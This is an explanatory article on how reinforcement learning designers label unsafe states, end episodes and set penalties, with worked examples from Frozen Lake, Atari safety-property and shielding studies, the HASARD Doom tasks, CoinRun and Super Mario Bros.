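# Specifying unsafe states and terminal penalties for reinforcement learning agents

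## Rewards, terminal states and penalties: the basic setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after every action, rather than specifying what the agent should do in each situation. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total of these numbers. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots and self-driving cars.

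Most such tasks contain outcomes that the agent should avoid on the way to its goal. A delivery robot should not run into people, and a character in a platform game should not fall into a pit. Engineers usually label certain situations unsafe, end the episode (one run of the task) when the agent enters one, and subtract a penalty from its reward. This method is simple to program but hard to get right. Engineers mostly choose the size of the penalty by rule of thumb, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Value Functions*, and its effect depends on every other number in the reward function.

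### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

A toy problem illustrates most of these. In the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a practice task in the Gymnasium software library, a player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it. The state is the player's square, so there are sixteen states. The actions are left, down, right and up. Because the ice is slippery, the default transition probabilities are 1/3 for moving in the chosen direction and 1/3 for sliding to each side. The reward is 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 for every other move.

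"Markov" means that what happens next can depend on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the state as a sufficient summary of the past. On the frozen lake, the player's square is enough. A game with momentum also needs velocity in the state, because a still picture of a character in mid-air does not show whether the character is rising or falling. A designer who labels danger by position alone may mark a spot as safe when it is safe only for a slow-moving agent.

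A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may name one action or give each action a probability. To compare policies we need a single score for an episode, and that score is the return, the sum of the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, all rewards count equally. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later than another counts for about 37% as much. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a second interpretation of the same formula, in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ at every step of permanently entering a "death" state with zero reward. At γ = 0.99, such an agent would last 100 steps on average.

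Discounting shrinks penalties too. In the notation of Massiani and colleagues, a penalty p for a failure t steps from now lowers the return by γᵗp. If p is 100 and γ is 0.99, a failure 100 steps away lowers the return by about 37, and one 500 steps away lowers it by less than 1. Setting the penalty to 100 therefore doesn't determine how much the failure counts when the agent makes the decision that leads to it.

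The value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a given policy. On the frozen lake with γ = 1, the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. The value of a state equals the expected sum of the next reward and γ times the value of the next state, and most learning algorithms rely on this recursion. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to its discounted estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the old state some way towards that sum. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping.

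### Terminal states and time limits

A terminal state ends the episode, so no reward can follow it. Theorists often prefer a process that never stops, and they get the same effect with an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0. Practical software needs an explicit rule for when an episode ends. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that decides whether a state is terminal, separate from the reward function, and notes that it matches no element of the classical definition.

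The value after a terminal state is 0. If the agent falls into a pit and the episode ends with a final reward of −P, the algorithm moves its value estimate towards −P, with nothing added for future rewards. How bad this is for the agent depends on the rewards it would otherwise have received. Ending the episode forfeits any reward left in the level, but it also stops further losses, so an agent that receives a negative reward at every step can get a higher return by dying early.

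Truncation cuts an episode off because the experimenter has run out of time, although the task could have gone on. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a terminal state, the best policy may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash just afterwards, because later rewards don't count. If the finish is a truncation, the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the car would have earned by driving on, and the car learns to finish more slowly and under control.

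Programmers could easily confuse real endings with time-outs, because older versions of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, reported both with one flag, "done". Version 0.26 replaced it with "terminated" and "truncated", according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. If a program treats a time-out as a real ending, the agent learns that no reward can follow a state that is in fact safe. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a grid experiment in which an agent trained this way failed to learn the policy that is best when there is no time limit. When a program instead treats a fatal fall as a time-out, the algorithm adds to the penalty an estimate of future reward from the bottom of the pit, where the agent has never acted and so has no data.

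### Labelling, ending and penalising

The mathematical literature tends to combine the unsafe label, the end of the episode and the penalty. Massiani and colleagues define a failure set of states that the system should never visit, make it absorbing, and subtract a constant from the reward when the system reaches it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) starts from the set of all absorbing states, including goals, and marks some of them as unsafe. In software, each is a separate piece of code, and designers often use one without the others.

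In Frozen Lake, moving into a hole ends the episode but carries no penalty. The agent gets a reward of 0, the same as for a step on solid ice, and loses only the chance to earn the reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that wanders until the 100-step limit also scores 0, so the default reward doesn't distinguish falling into a hole from running out of time. Users can set the reward for holes separately, for example to −1, without changing the rule that ends the episode.

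The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* does the reverse. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns with a cliff along the bottom edge, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start, but the episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. The shortest safe route takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. An agent that steps off the cliff on its first move and then takes that route has a return of −113. Because the agent recovers completely from the fall, the environment is a fair model of a robot that someone can pick up and put back, but a poor one for a robot that breaks.

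A designer can also label a state unsafe without changing the reward or ending the episode. MASA, a library for safe reinforcement learning, includes a coloured grid in which the blue state is unsafe. In MASA's *Labels, Costs, and Infos*, one function attaches the label "blue" to the state and another turns that label into a cost of 1, which the program records separately from the reward and the signals that end the episode. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, every step likewise returns reward and cost as separate outputs. An ordinary learning algorithm uses only the reward, so the label affects behaviour only if the designer either chooses an algorithm that also uses the cost or incorporates the cost into the reward.

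Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs a cost signal separate from the reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that designers would do better to include a suitable penalty in the reward. In one experiment, they modified a navigation task from Safety Gym, a set of test environments, so that any collision with a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They describe the modified task as much harder than the original, although the robot and the hazards were the same.

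The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, in which the agent steers a small spacecraft down to a landing pad, has an unsafe state, a terminal state and a penalty. If the lander's body touches the moon, the program treats it as a crash, ends the episode and subtracts 100 points. A safe landing earns 100 points, and the episode also ends when the craft comes to rest. Because the episode ends in both cases, only the reward marks one as a success and the other as a failure. The task also subtracts a little reward for tilting, a penalty that involves neither an unsafe state nor the end of the episode.

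### A small platform level

A small invented level of a platform game, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how the numbers in these environments interact. The character has to reach a coin that gives a reward of +10, and each step gives a reward of −0.1. A safe detour takes 20 steps. Jumping over a pit instead takes 5 steps but ends in the pit with probability q. The designer has labelled the pit unsafe. Falling in ends the episode with a penalty P, so the agent also misses the coin. There is no time limit, and γ is 1.

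The detour always has the same return:

10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8

The jump has two possible results. If the character lands, the return is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If it falls, the return is −0.5 − P. Weighting each by its probability gives the expected return:

−0.5 + 10(1 − q) − qP

The first term is the negative reward for the five steps, which the agent receives whether it lands or falls. The second is the reward for the coin, which it gets only if it lands. The third is the penalty P, weighted by the probability q of a fall. For any q above zero, the detour has the higher expected return if P is large enough.

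Both formulas depend on the designer's choices about what happens after a fall and whether to discount rewards. If a fall sent the character back to the start, as in Cliff Walking, the character could still collect the coin, and the expression for the jump would no longer hold. Discounting would also change the comparison. At γ = 0.99, the coin is worth about 8.3 at the end of the detour and 9.6 at the end of the jump, so a designer who lowers γ for technical reasons also makes the jump more attractive.

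### Learning that the pit is bad

A person reading this description knows that pits should be avoided, but the agent starts without this knowledge. It can learn what is good or bad only from rewards, and it receives the reward for an action only after taking it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that an agent learning with neither prior knowledge nor a model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized for it.

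Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated return for each action in each state, illustrates this. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used it in a grid with a lava square, where every step gave a reward of −0.1. All estimates began at 0, each new experience moved an estimate one tenth of the way towards the latest result, and the agent took a random action one time in ten. With these settings, the estimates for moves the agent has tried soon fall slightly below 0 because of the step reward, while those for untried moves stay at 0. Until the goal's reward has propagated back through the grid, an untried step into the lava therefore has a higher estimate than the safe steps already taken. One step into the lava with a penalty of P lowers its estimate to −0.1P, and ten in a row lower it to about −0.65P.

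Learning is even slower when falls happen by chance. Suppose that q is 0.01 in the platform level. The first fall then comes, on average, at the hundredth jump, and an agent that jumps 20 times has an 82% chance of never falling. Each jump without a fall returns 9.5, compared with 8 for the detour. Until the first fall, the agent's experience therefore favours the jump, and that experience is the same whether the designer sets P at 1 or at a million.

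There are ways to reduce this problem. Saunders and colleagues mention letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, where they do no damage, though they doubt that anyone can simulate people well enough for the tasks where safety matters most. Ding points out that an agent need not learn entirely from scratch, because it can now get broad knowledge of the world from foundation models, which are large networks trained beforehand on general data. Such an agent might well be cautious around a pit from the start.

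General knowledge helps less when a state is dangerous only because the designer says it is. In one experiment, Saunders and colleagues used the video game Pong and defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. The ordinary game doesn't penalize this, and an agent trained on the score alone, without oversight, entered that area more than ten thousand times.

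## Deciding which outcomes count as unsafe

The researchers invented the danger zone in the Pong experiment. Most designers have less freedom because some outcomes are plainly worse than others, but they still have to decide which ones to label unsafe. They must settle how bad an outcome has to be to qualify, when in training the agent must start avoiding it, whether all unsafe outcomes count equally, and whether the label applies to a state, an action or a whole sequence of events.

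### What a label has to settle

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a self-driving car, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, but driving too slowly is not, because the car can unlearn it over time. They give no formula for this distinction and leave it to the overseer's judgement. It does not depend on how much reward the agent loses. A car that drives too slowly for its whole journey may score worse than one that hits a pedestrian and arrives on time, but only the second has caused a catastrophe.

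The words "even at the start of training" make this standard demanding. A terminal penalty alone cannot meet it, because the agent has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it. A penalty can meet a weaker standard that applies only to the finished agent, which is usually enough when training takes place in a simulator. The choice of standard affects which failures an experimenter should count. An agent that crashes 500 times in its first week and never again meets the weaker standard but not the stricter one.

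Many methods use only one class of harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who propose a way to calculate the penalty, treat every unsafe state as maximally unsafe and note that this makes their agents very risk-averse. They point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest giving each harm its own weight. The agent would then pass close to hazards with a small weight and take a longer route around those with a large one. Their method also covers only unsafe states that end the episode, so it is poorly suited to harms like breaking a vase, after which a robot can usually carry on with its task.

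Weighting unsafe outcomes by severity can lead an agent to risk a severe outcome to avoid a minor one, which the designer may not intend. Suppose hitting the baby carries a penalty of 1,000 and breaking the vase a penalty of 1. A robot that has to choose between certainly breaking the vase and a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting the baby will take the chance, because the expected penalty is only 0.5. Raising the penalty for hitting the baby lowers the risk the robot will accept, but with any finite penalty it will still accept some small risk to the baby to avoid breaking the vase.

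The simplest label is a function of the state, L(s), with the value "safe" or "unsafe". In the small platform level, L is "unsafe" at the bottom of the pit and "safe" everywhere else. Such a label marks harm only after it has happened, which is enough for subtracting a penalty or counting accidents but too late for an overseer who wants to prevent the fall. Saunders and colleagues therefore label pairs of a state and an action, L(s, a). Standing at the edge of the pit is safe, and so is walking forward on level ground, but walking forward at the edge is unsafe.

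Some safety rules depend on the agent's past states as well as its current one. For example, a hospital robot may be allowed to enter an infectious ward and an ordinary ward, but must stop for disinfection before going from the first to the second, so whether its presence in the ordinary ward is safe depends on where it has been. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles rules like this with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of memory settings and switches between them according to the labels of each new state. The robot's automaton needs three settings: clean, contaminated and rule broken. The agent's state then becomes the pair (s, q), where s is the original state and q is the automaton's setting, and "unsafe" is once again a label on a state. However, an automaton with 30 settings can multiply the number of states by 30.

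The method works for what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows up within a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by later events. "Never enter the ordinary ward while contaminated" is a safety property, but "Return to the charging dock eventually" is not, because the robot might still return however long it has stayed away. The definition doesn't require the violation to do any harm, which matters for some of the rules researchers have written for games.

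### Three stipulated catastrophes

Atari games show how much the choice of unsafe outcomes is up to the designer. Researchers run these games in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment, where the agent typically sees the screen, chooses joystick actions and receives changes in the score as its reward. Saunders and colleagues observe that nothing in an Atari game is a catastrophe, since researchers do not care if an agent dies millions of times while mastering it. To study catastrophes, they therefore had to choose an outcome in each of three games to count as one.

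Researchers defined unsafe outcomes separately for three video games. In Pong, the agent must not enter a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it from enemy fire. In Road Runner, where the player is a bird fleeing from a coyote, it must not lose a life on Level 1.

These catastrophes affect the score differently. The Pong zone has no effect on it. In Space Invaders, a player normally benefits from keeping the barriers, but forbidding the agent from shooting them also rules out a possible strategy, which is to shoot a slit through a barrier and fire from behind it. Saunders and colleagues found that their agent did not appear to use this strategy and that blocking such shots did not hurt its performance. In Road Runner, avoiding the catastrophe can lower the score, because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part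 of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would on the harder Level 2.

All three catastrophes are what Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning that the agent can still prevent them by changing course shortly beforehand. For example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier and no last-moment move will help. The researchers wanted a person to watch the agent and block catastrophic actions. If a catastrophe is locally avoidable, that person only needs to recognise imminent danger and supply a safe action, which takes no skill at the game.

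Limiting the experiment to locally avoidable catastrophes made it possible but also made the problem easier. Even so, the system Saunders and colleagues built, in which a trained program took over from the human overseer, prevented every catastrophe only in Pong and Space Invaders. Driving, as they acknowledge, involves both accidents that are locally avoidable and accidents that are not. A driver can brake for a pedestrian some distance ahead, but a car that enters a bend much too fast may already be unable to avoid a crash. A designer who labels only locally avoidable harms will leave out some of the worst ones.

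### Forty-three properties for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) provides a much larger set of labels, with 43 safety properties covering about 30 games. Each property divides a game's states into safe and unsafe, and an agent satisfies the property only if it never enters an unsafe state.

Their first difficulty was measurement. The complete state of an Atari game fits in 128 bytes of memory plus a few registers and timers, but the researchers found those bytes hard to interpret even for simple properties. They turned to information that was easier to read:

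- **Lives.** For "don't lose a life", the program labels a state unsafe if the life counter is lower than in the previous state.
- **Score.** In Boxing, the opponent knocks the player out by landing 100 hits, and the player loses points in no other way. The program therefore adds up the lost points and labels the state unsafe when the total reaches −100.
- **Screen images.** In Assault, a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. The life counter doesn't distinguish this from other deaths, so the program has to examine the colour of particular pixels or track objects on the screen. This took the most work and was the most prone to error.

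The first two labels depend on the past, although the researchers describe their labels as functions of the state. Detecting a drop in lives requires comparing the current state with the previous one, and the Boxing rule requires a running total.

Some properties are far easier to satisfy than others, and the researchers singled out two groups. A property is "shallow" if, at most ten frames before reaching any unsafe state, the agent must have been in a state from which it could still have stayed safe. This is close to local avoidability, but with a specific limit on the number of frames. Not overheating the gun in Assault is a shallow property because the player can stop firing. Staying in bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk is another, because the player can turn back a few frames before stepping out.

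A property is "minimal" if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of the human reference score. One such property in Bowling is that the player never misses all the pins. This property is minimal but not shallow, since the ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before it misses. Many of the other properties require nearly perfect play. In Freeway, the player guides a bird across a busy road and must never touch a car. Under another Bowling property, every throw that is not a strike is unsafe.

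### How the trained agents performed

The researchers tested seven agents that others had already trained with five well-known methods (DQN, A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow), some of which had more than one implementation. Both the agents and the Atari games, once started, were deterministic, so the researchers varied the start by letting each game run for a different short time before handing control to the agent. They played every game from all 30 resulting starting points, which made the test exhaustive within this set-up. A single unsafe state in the 30 runs counted as a violation.

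Every agent violated the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties, 3 of them minimal, held for every agent. Of the 301 agent-property pairs, 72 passed. The failures did not match what people find difficult. Some agents never died in games where people struggle to survive, yet every agent overheated the gun in Assault. In most cases, an agent satisfied a property in all 30 runs or in none, so small differences in the starting point rarely decided the outcome.

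Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69 between reward and the share of safe runs. The researchers conclude that the score rewards progress but is an incomplete guide to safety. This would explain why nearly all the properties that every agent satisfied were minimal ones, which an agent must satisfy to make progress and so learns as a by-product. They also suggest that training for a high average is a poor way to guarantee worst-case behavior, because an agent can occasionally lose a life and still have an excellent average.

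Giacobbe and colleagues then tried to repair the trained agents without retraining them. They added a "shield", a program that checks the agent's actions and overrides dangerous ones. Before each move, the shield uses the emulator to simulate a fixed number of steps ahead. If the agent's preferred action leads to an unsafe state, the shield resets the emulator to the present and tries other actions. It rejects any action after which every continuation becomes unsafe within that number of steps, then picks the remaining action that the agent ranks highest. If no action is safe, it keeps the agent's preferred action.

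According to the team's conference poster, a shield that looked three steps ahead was enough to make all agents satisfy all the shallow properties, which the researchers considered simple. These included the ones on overheating in Assault and stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk. The shield also prevented violations of some harder properties that an agent had already satisfied in most runs.

The shield did little for the other properties. With a limit of five steps, 26 of the 43 properties remained unsatisfied in every run of the DQN agent, both with and without the shield, and 21 did for the IQN agent. Looking further ahead takes too much computation. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences of five actions, and each further step multiplies the number by 18. The shield usually examines far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first, but it could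 not look hundreds of frames ahead to stop a bad throw in Bowling. An agent can also enter a dead end, from which every path leads to failure, long before the failure is within the shield's five-step range.

The repaired agents scored only slightly higher on average than the originals. Giacobbe and colleagues think this helps explain why ordinary training had not removed the violations, since avoiding them earned the agent very little.

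### Is a missed strike unsafe?

Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties "highly subjective", but defend it by saying that a highly reliable and robust agent should satisfy all of them at all times. That is a reasonable test of reliability, but it stretches the meaning of "unsafe". A bowler who throws nine strikes out of ten is very good, and the tenth throw harms nobody, so by the standard of Saunders and colleagues the miss is an ordinary imperfection.

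"Always throw a strike" is on the list because it meets the technical definition of a safety property: a missed strike happens at a definite moment, and no later throw can undo it. This definition is useful for checking software, because the same methods can check for a missed strike and for a collision. However, it makes the results a poor measure of danger. The count of 24 properties that every agent violated mixes careless errors, such as overheating a gun, with failures to play almost perfectly. The finding about Assault is more informative than the total because every agent broke a rule that was easy to follow, even though breaking it lost the agent a life.

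The mixture would matter even more if a designer used the same list for training and ended the episode with a penalty at every unsafe state. A beginner at Bowling would then rarely get beyond the first throw and would have little chance to improve. In Assault, an agent that overheats the gun already loses a life. Before labelling an outcome unsafe, a designer can ask how much reward the agent should give up to make it less likely. The agent should give up a great deal to protect a pedestrian's life. The value of a strike is already included in the score, so a separate label adds nothing.

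### Later Atari rules

Both Atari studies are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of what agents can do. Giacobbe and colleagues tested training methods from 2015 to 2018, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. Their labels have lasted longer, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) reused them for a small set of games in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*. Their shield looks ahead in a learned model of the game and does not need access to the emulator, so it can work during training. They counted violations from the start of training, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues had examined only finished agents. The shield sharply reduced the rate of violations, and in some games the agent also learned faster or ended with a better score.

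*RECREG* has newer rules for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Under one rule, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must never run out of oxygen and must never be hit. The surfacing requirement applies only after the submarine has left the surface, so whether a state counts as unsafe depends on what happened earlier in the game. The requirements can also conflict, since a submarine that is low on oxygen and has found no diver must break one of them. A second rule gives the submarine 30 steps to reach the surface after picking up a diver. The automaton that tracks this rule has to count the steps, so it needs just over 30 memory settings, compared with 5 for the first rule.

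Goodall and Belardinelli's method scored higher than the alternatives they tested under both rules, with a low rate of violations. But an agent trained without any safety rule also rarely violated the first rule, which they explain is close to good play. A rule that a score-seeking agent would follow anyway is a weak test of a safety method, even if the rule is sensible. The 30-step limit is a better test because it is more arbitrary.

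Individual researchers still add these rules themselves. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a new set of test environments, lists the standard Atari games and Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels, as having no safety component. Anyone studying safety in them has to supply the labels. The MASA library, which the *RECREG* experiments also use, does include rules, but for small worlds such as coloured grids and a miniature Pac-Man.

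### HASARD: costs in a first-person game

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) designed the games and labels in *HASARD* together. They built six tasks, each with three difficulty levels, in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter Doom. The agent gets a first-person view of the game. The program returns a cost separately from the reward, and the experimenter sets a budget for the total cost of an episode.

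The table gives average results on the easiest level. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that ignores the cost. PPOPID is a version of PPO that continually adjusts the weight on the cost to keep the cost near the budget.

| Task | Source of reward | Source of cost | Budget | PPO: reward / cost | PPOPID: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons | Carrying too much weight | 50 | 9.7 / 109 | 9.0 / 50 |
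| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up harmful items | 5 | 50.8 / 52 | 38.2 / 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | Killing enemies | Killing neutral characters | 5 | 78.6 / 41 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items | Health lost on lava | 50 | 51.6 / 173 | 45.2 / 51 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Health lost in falls | 50 | 243 / 476 | 232 / 44 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Exploding barrels | Killing neutral characters, losing health | 5 | 29.7 / 14.3 | 26.5 / 5.3 |

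Some of these costs are recognisable harms, such as killing a bystander. Others are more arbitrary, like the forbidden zone in Pong. The "harmful" items in Remedy Rush are ammunition and armour bonuses, which would help a player in the original Doom. In Volcanic Venture, the same armour bonuses earn the reward.

Most of the penalties scale with the amount of harm. In Precipice Plunge, a fall of up to 96 units does no damage, and each further unit takes away 0.1 points of health, so a fall of 196 units takes away 10. Detonator's Dilemma puts two kinds of harm on one scale. The penalty is 1 for killing a neutral character and 0.04 for each point of health the agent loses. Losing 25 points of health therefore counts as much as killing one neutral character, and losing all 100 counts as much as killing four. A different ratio between the two penalties would change which barrels are worth shooting.

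Tomilin and colleagues also made sure that the agent can always avoid the cost. On the harder levels of Volcanic Venture, the platforms above the lava change position during the game. The agent becomes briefly invulnerable when they do, so it incurs no cost from a change it could not have escaped. Avoidability is another criterion for a good label, at least in a test of an agent's choices. If some of the cost comes from bad luck, the total is a less accurate measure of how the agent behaved.

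Staying within the cost budget reduced reward much more in some tasks than in others. In Precipice Plunge, the PPO agent jumped straight down, while the PPOPID agent learned to follow the winding path and earned only about 5% less reward. In Collateral Damage, where rockets take time to arrive and bystanders wander into the blast, staying within the budget reduced reward by about 45%. On the hardest level of Precipice Plunge, which has moving pillars instead of a staircase, PPOPID kept the cost just under 50 but earned 54 points to PPO's 487. PPOPID kept the cost below or close to the budget across all tasks and levels, and no other method did so as consistently.

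The difficulty was partly perceptual, because the agent has to judge height, distance and the identity of objects from an image, while the program calculates the cost from exact game data. When the researchers coloured each type of object uniformly in Armament Burden, PPOPID's reward on the second level rose by 21% at a similar cost.

The simplest use of the labels, subtracting the cost from the reward, gave erratic results. It worked very well on the first level of Precipice Plunge, where the agent earned 238 points at a cost of less than 1. In Collateral Damage, the cost was 24, almost five times the budget. On the two harder levels of Remedy Rush, the agent earned almost no reward and incurred almost no cost, so it had learned to leave the items alone.

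Finally, Tomilin and colleagues relabeled violations as something like catastrophes instead of degrees of harm. A single violation either ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. Touching lava is fatal, for example, and an agent that picks up too much weight loses all its weapons. Agents trained with the two safety-minded methods they tested mostly became too cautious to do anything useful, with rewards near zero in four of the six tasks. In Precipice Plunge, however, the agent trained with PPOLag, which adjusts the weight of the penalty for violations during training, learned to climb down almost without falling and earned 194 points. The PPO agent earned 38 because its first leap ended the episode.

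## How platform games are labelled: CoinRun, Super Mario Bros and others

HASARD designed its games and their costs together, but anyone studying safety in a platform game usually starts from a finished game. In it, a character runs and jumps towards a goal past hazards that already kill it: fixed ones, such as pits, lava and spikes, and moving enemies. Many platform games also have a timer and a number of lives. In some, a character with a power-up, a bonus that makes it bigger or gives it a weapon, survives one hit but loses the bonus.

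Falling into lava clearly belongs on a list of unsafe outcomes. It is harder to decide whether to include losing a power-up, crushing an enemy, or running against a wall until the time is up. In practice, how these cases are labelled often depends on a few lines of reward code.

### How a fall becomes a number

The sample code in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) runs a platform game called CoinRun. The learning algorithm interacts with the game through a function called "step", which takes one action and returns the new picture of the game, the reward, a flag called "done" and a dictionary of extra information called "info". The game sets "done" to true both when the character falls into a chasm and when it reaches the goal, so only the reward can distinguish the two, as in Lunar Lander. The designer chooses the reward for falling, which may be 0.

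Standard algorithms ignore the info dictionary, but experimenters can use it to count accidents. In Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, the dictionary has an entry called "prev_level_complete", which is 1 if the agent finished the level, according to the instructions on GitHub. The entry is 0 after either a death or a timeout, so an experimenter counting deaths also has to check how long the episode lasted. Each Procgen game has its own time limit, according to EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game at once.

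The commonly used software version of Super Mario Bros provides much more information through its info dictionary. PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* lists entries for Mario's position, the lives and time left, the coins, the score, whether Mario has reached the flag, and whether he is small, tall or able to throw fireballs. A designer could use these entries to label most mishaps. If Mario changes from tall to small between two steps, something has hit him. Losing a life very low on the screen suggests that he fell into a pit, while losing one at ground level suggests that an enemy killed him. Like the life-counter labels for Atari games, these rules have to compare two successive states.

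The same package still uses the single "done" flag that Gym abandoned in version 0.26. The newer Gym requires five values from each step, but the game returns four, which causes an error. DI-engine's user guide, *Gym-Super-Mario-Bros*, reproduces the error message and solves the problem by installing an older Gym. The program then runs, but one flag covers winning, dying and running out of time.

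### CoinRun and its relatives

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any obstacle kills the character at once. The only reward is a fixed positive one for taking the coin. An episode ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

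Death and timeout therefore both give 0, as in Frozen Lake. That was enough for the researchers to compare success rates. Their better network design, trained on 100 levels, solved 99.4% of those levels but only 66.6% of new ones. With 500 training levels, it solved 80.3% of new ones, and with an unlimited supply, 98.3%. The remaining episodes ended in death or timeout, but the published success rates do not separate the two, so an agent that failed a third of new levels by stopping at chasms would have the same score as one that failed them by jumping in.

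Death has no penalty, but the discount factor determines how much risk of death is worth taking to save time. The researchers used γ = 0.999. Suppose a shortcut gets the character to the coin 100 steps sooner than a safe route but kills it with probability q. The two routes have equal expected returns when 1 − q = 0.999¹⁰⁰, which gives q = 9.5%, so an agent that maximises this return will take the shortcut if the chance of death is any lower. The researchers chose γ to suit the length of the levels, which take a good player between 50 and 500 steps, and not to express a view about risk.

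In a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across a level with moving monsters. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them gives another 9. An agent that dies keeps the reward for the coins it has already collected and misses the rest, so how much it loses by dying depends on how much reward is left to collect.

CoinRun later became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) list CoinRun's hazards as stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The highest possible return is 10, the value of the coin. To measure what an agent could score without skill, they trained one with its view of the game blanked out, and it averaged 5. It must have reached the coin in about half the levels without seeing any hazards, so a high success rate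 in CoinRun is less evidence of caution than it appears.

The Procgen version of CoinRun also no longer displays the character's speed, which is relevant to safety. The original showed horizontal and vertical speed as two small squares in the corner of the picture. Cobbe and colleagues say that leaving these out makes the game significantly harder. By default, their agents receive one picture at a time, so they cannot see the speed directly.

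Procgen has three more platform games, with similar rules:

- **Jumper.** A rabbit looks for a carrot, which gives the only reward. Spikes destroy it on contact.
- **Climber.** The character climbs from platform to platform among lethal flying monsters. Each star gives a small reward, and collecting all of them gives a larger one.
- **Ninja.** The character jumps across narrow ledges to reach a mushroom and can clear bombs out of the way with throwing stars.

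None of these descriptions includes a penalty for dying. For one of their algorithms, the researchers set the lowest possible return to 0 in every Procgen game except FruitBot, where a robot loses reward for picking up anything that isn't fruit. In Plunder, a shooting game, an agent that hits a friendly ship loses no reward immediately, but it loses a large amount of the time it has left to earn more.

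Some randomly generated levels may be impossible to complete, which is a further problem for a labeller. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable but do not guarantee it. Jumper's level generator never puts two obstacles side by side, and Climber's leaves out any enemy that would block the only way up. If an impossible level is generated despite these rules, the agent can only die or run out of time, so a count of deaths would include some from levels that no policy could complete.

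### Super Mario Bros

The Super Mario Bros package rewards speed. According to its documentation, the reward for each step is

r = v + c + d

where v is the change in Mario's horizontal position, c is a penalty for time passing on the game clock, and d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise. Moving left makes v negative. The program then clips the total to the range from −15 to 15. The documentation is inconsistent about c. It defines c as the clock reading before the step minus the reading after it, which is positive for a clock that counts down, but also describes c as negative whenever the clock ticks. The negative sign must be the intended one, since the purpose of c is to stop Mario from standing still.

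A penalty of 15 is small on this scale because v counts pixels, so dying cancels out only 15 pixels of progress, about 6% of the width of the screen. Most of the reward lost by dying comes from the progress that Mario no longer makes. If a designer changes d to −100 but leaves the clip in place, the reward for the fatal step is still −15. Forward movement can also offset part of the original penalty. If Mario moves 3 pixels to the right in the step that kills him, and the clock doesn't tick, the reward is −12.

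DI-engine lists three ways for an episode to end: Mario wins, Mario dies or the countdown ends. In the original game, running out of time kills Mario (Super Mario Wiki, *Time Limit*), so a timeout probably brings the same −15 as a fall. A death ends the episode in the single-level versions, which allow only one life, but not necessarily in the full game, which allows three.

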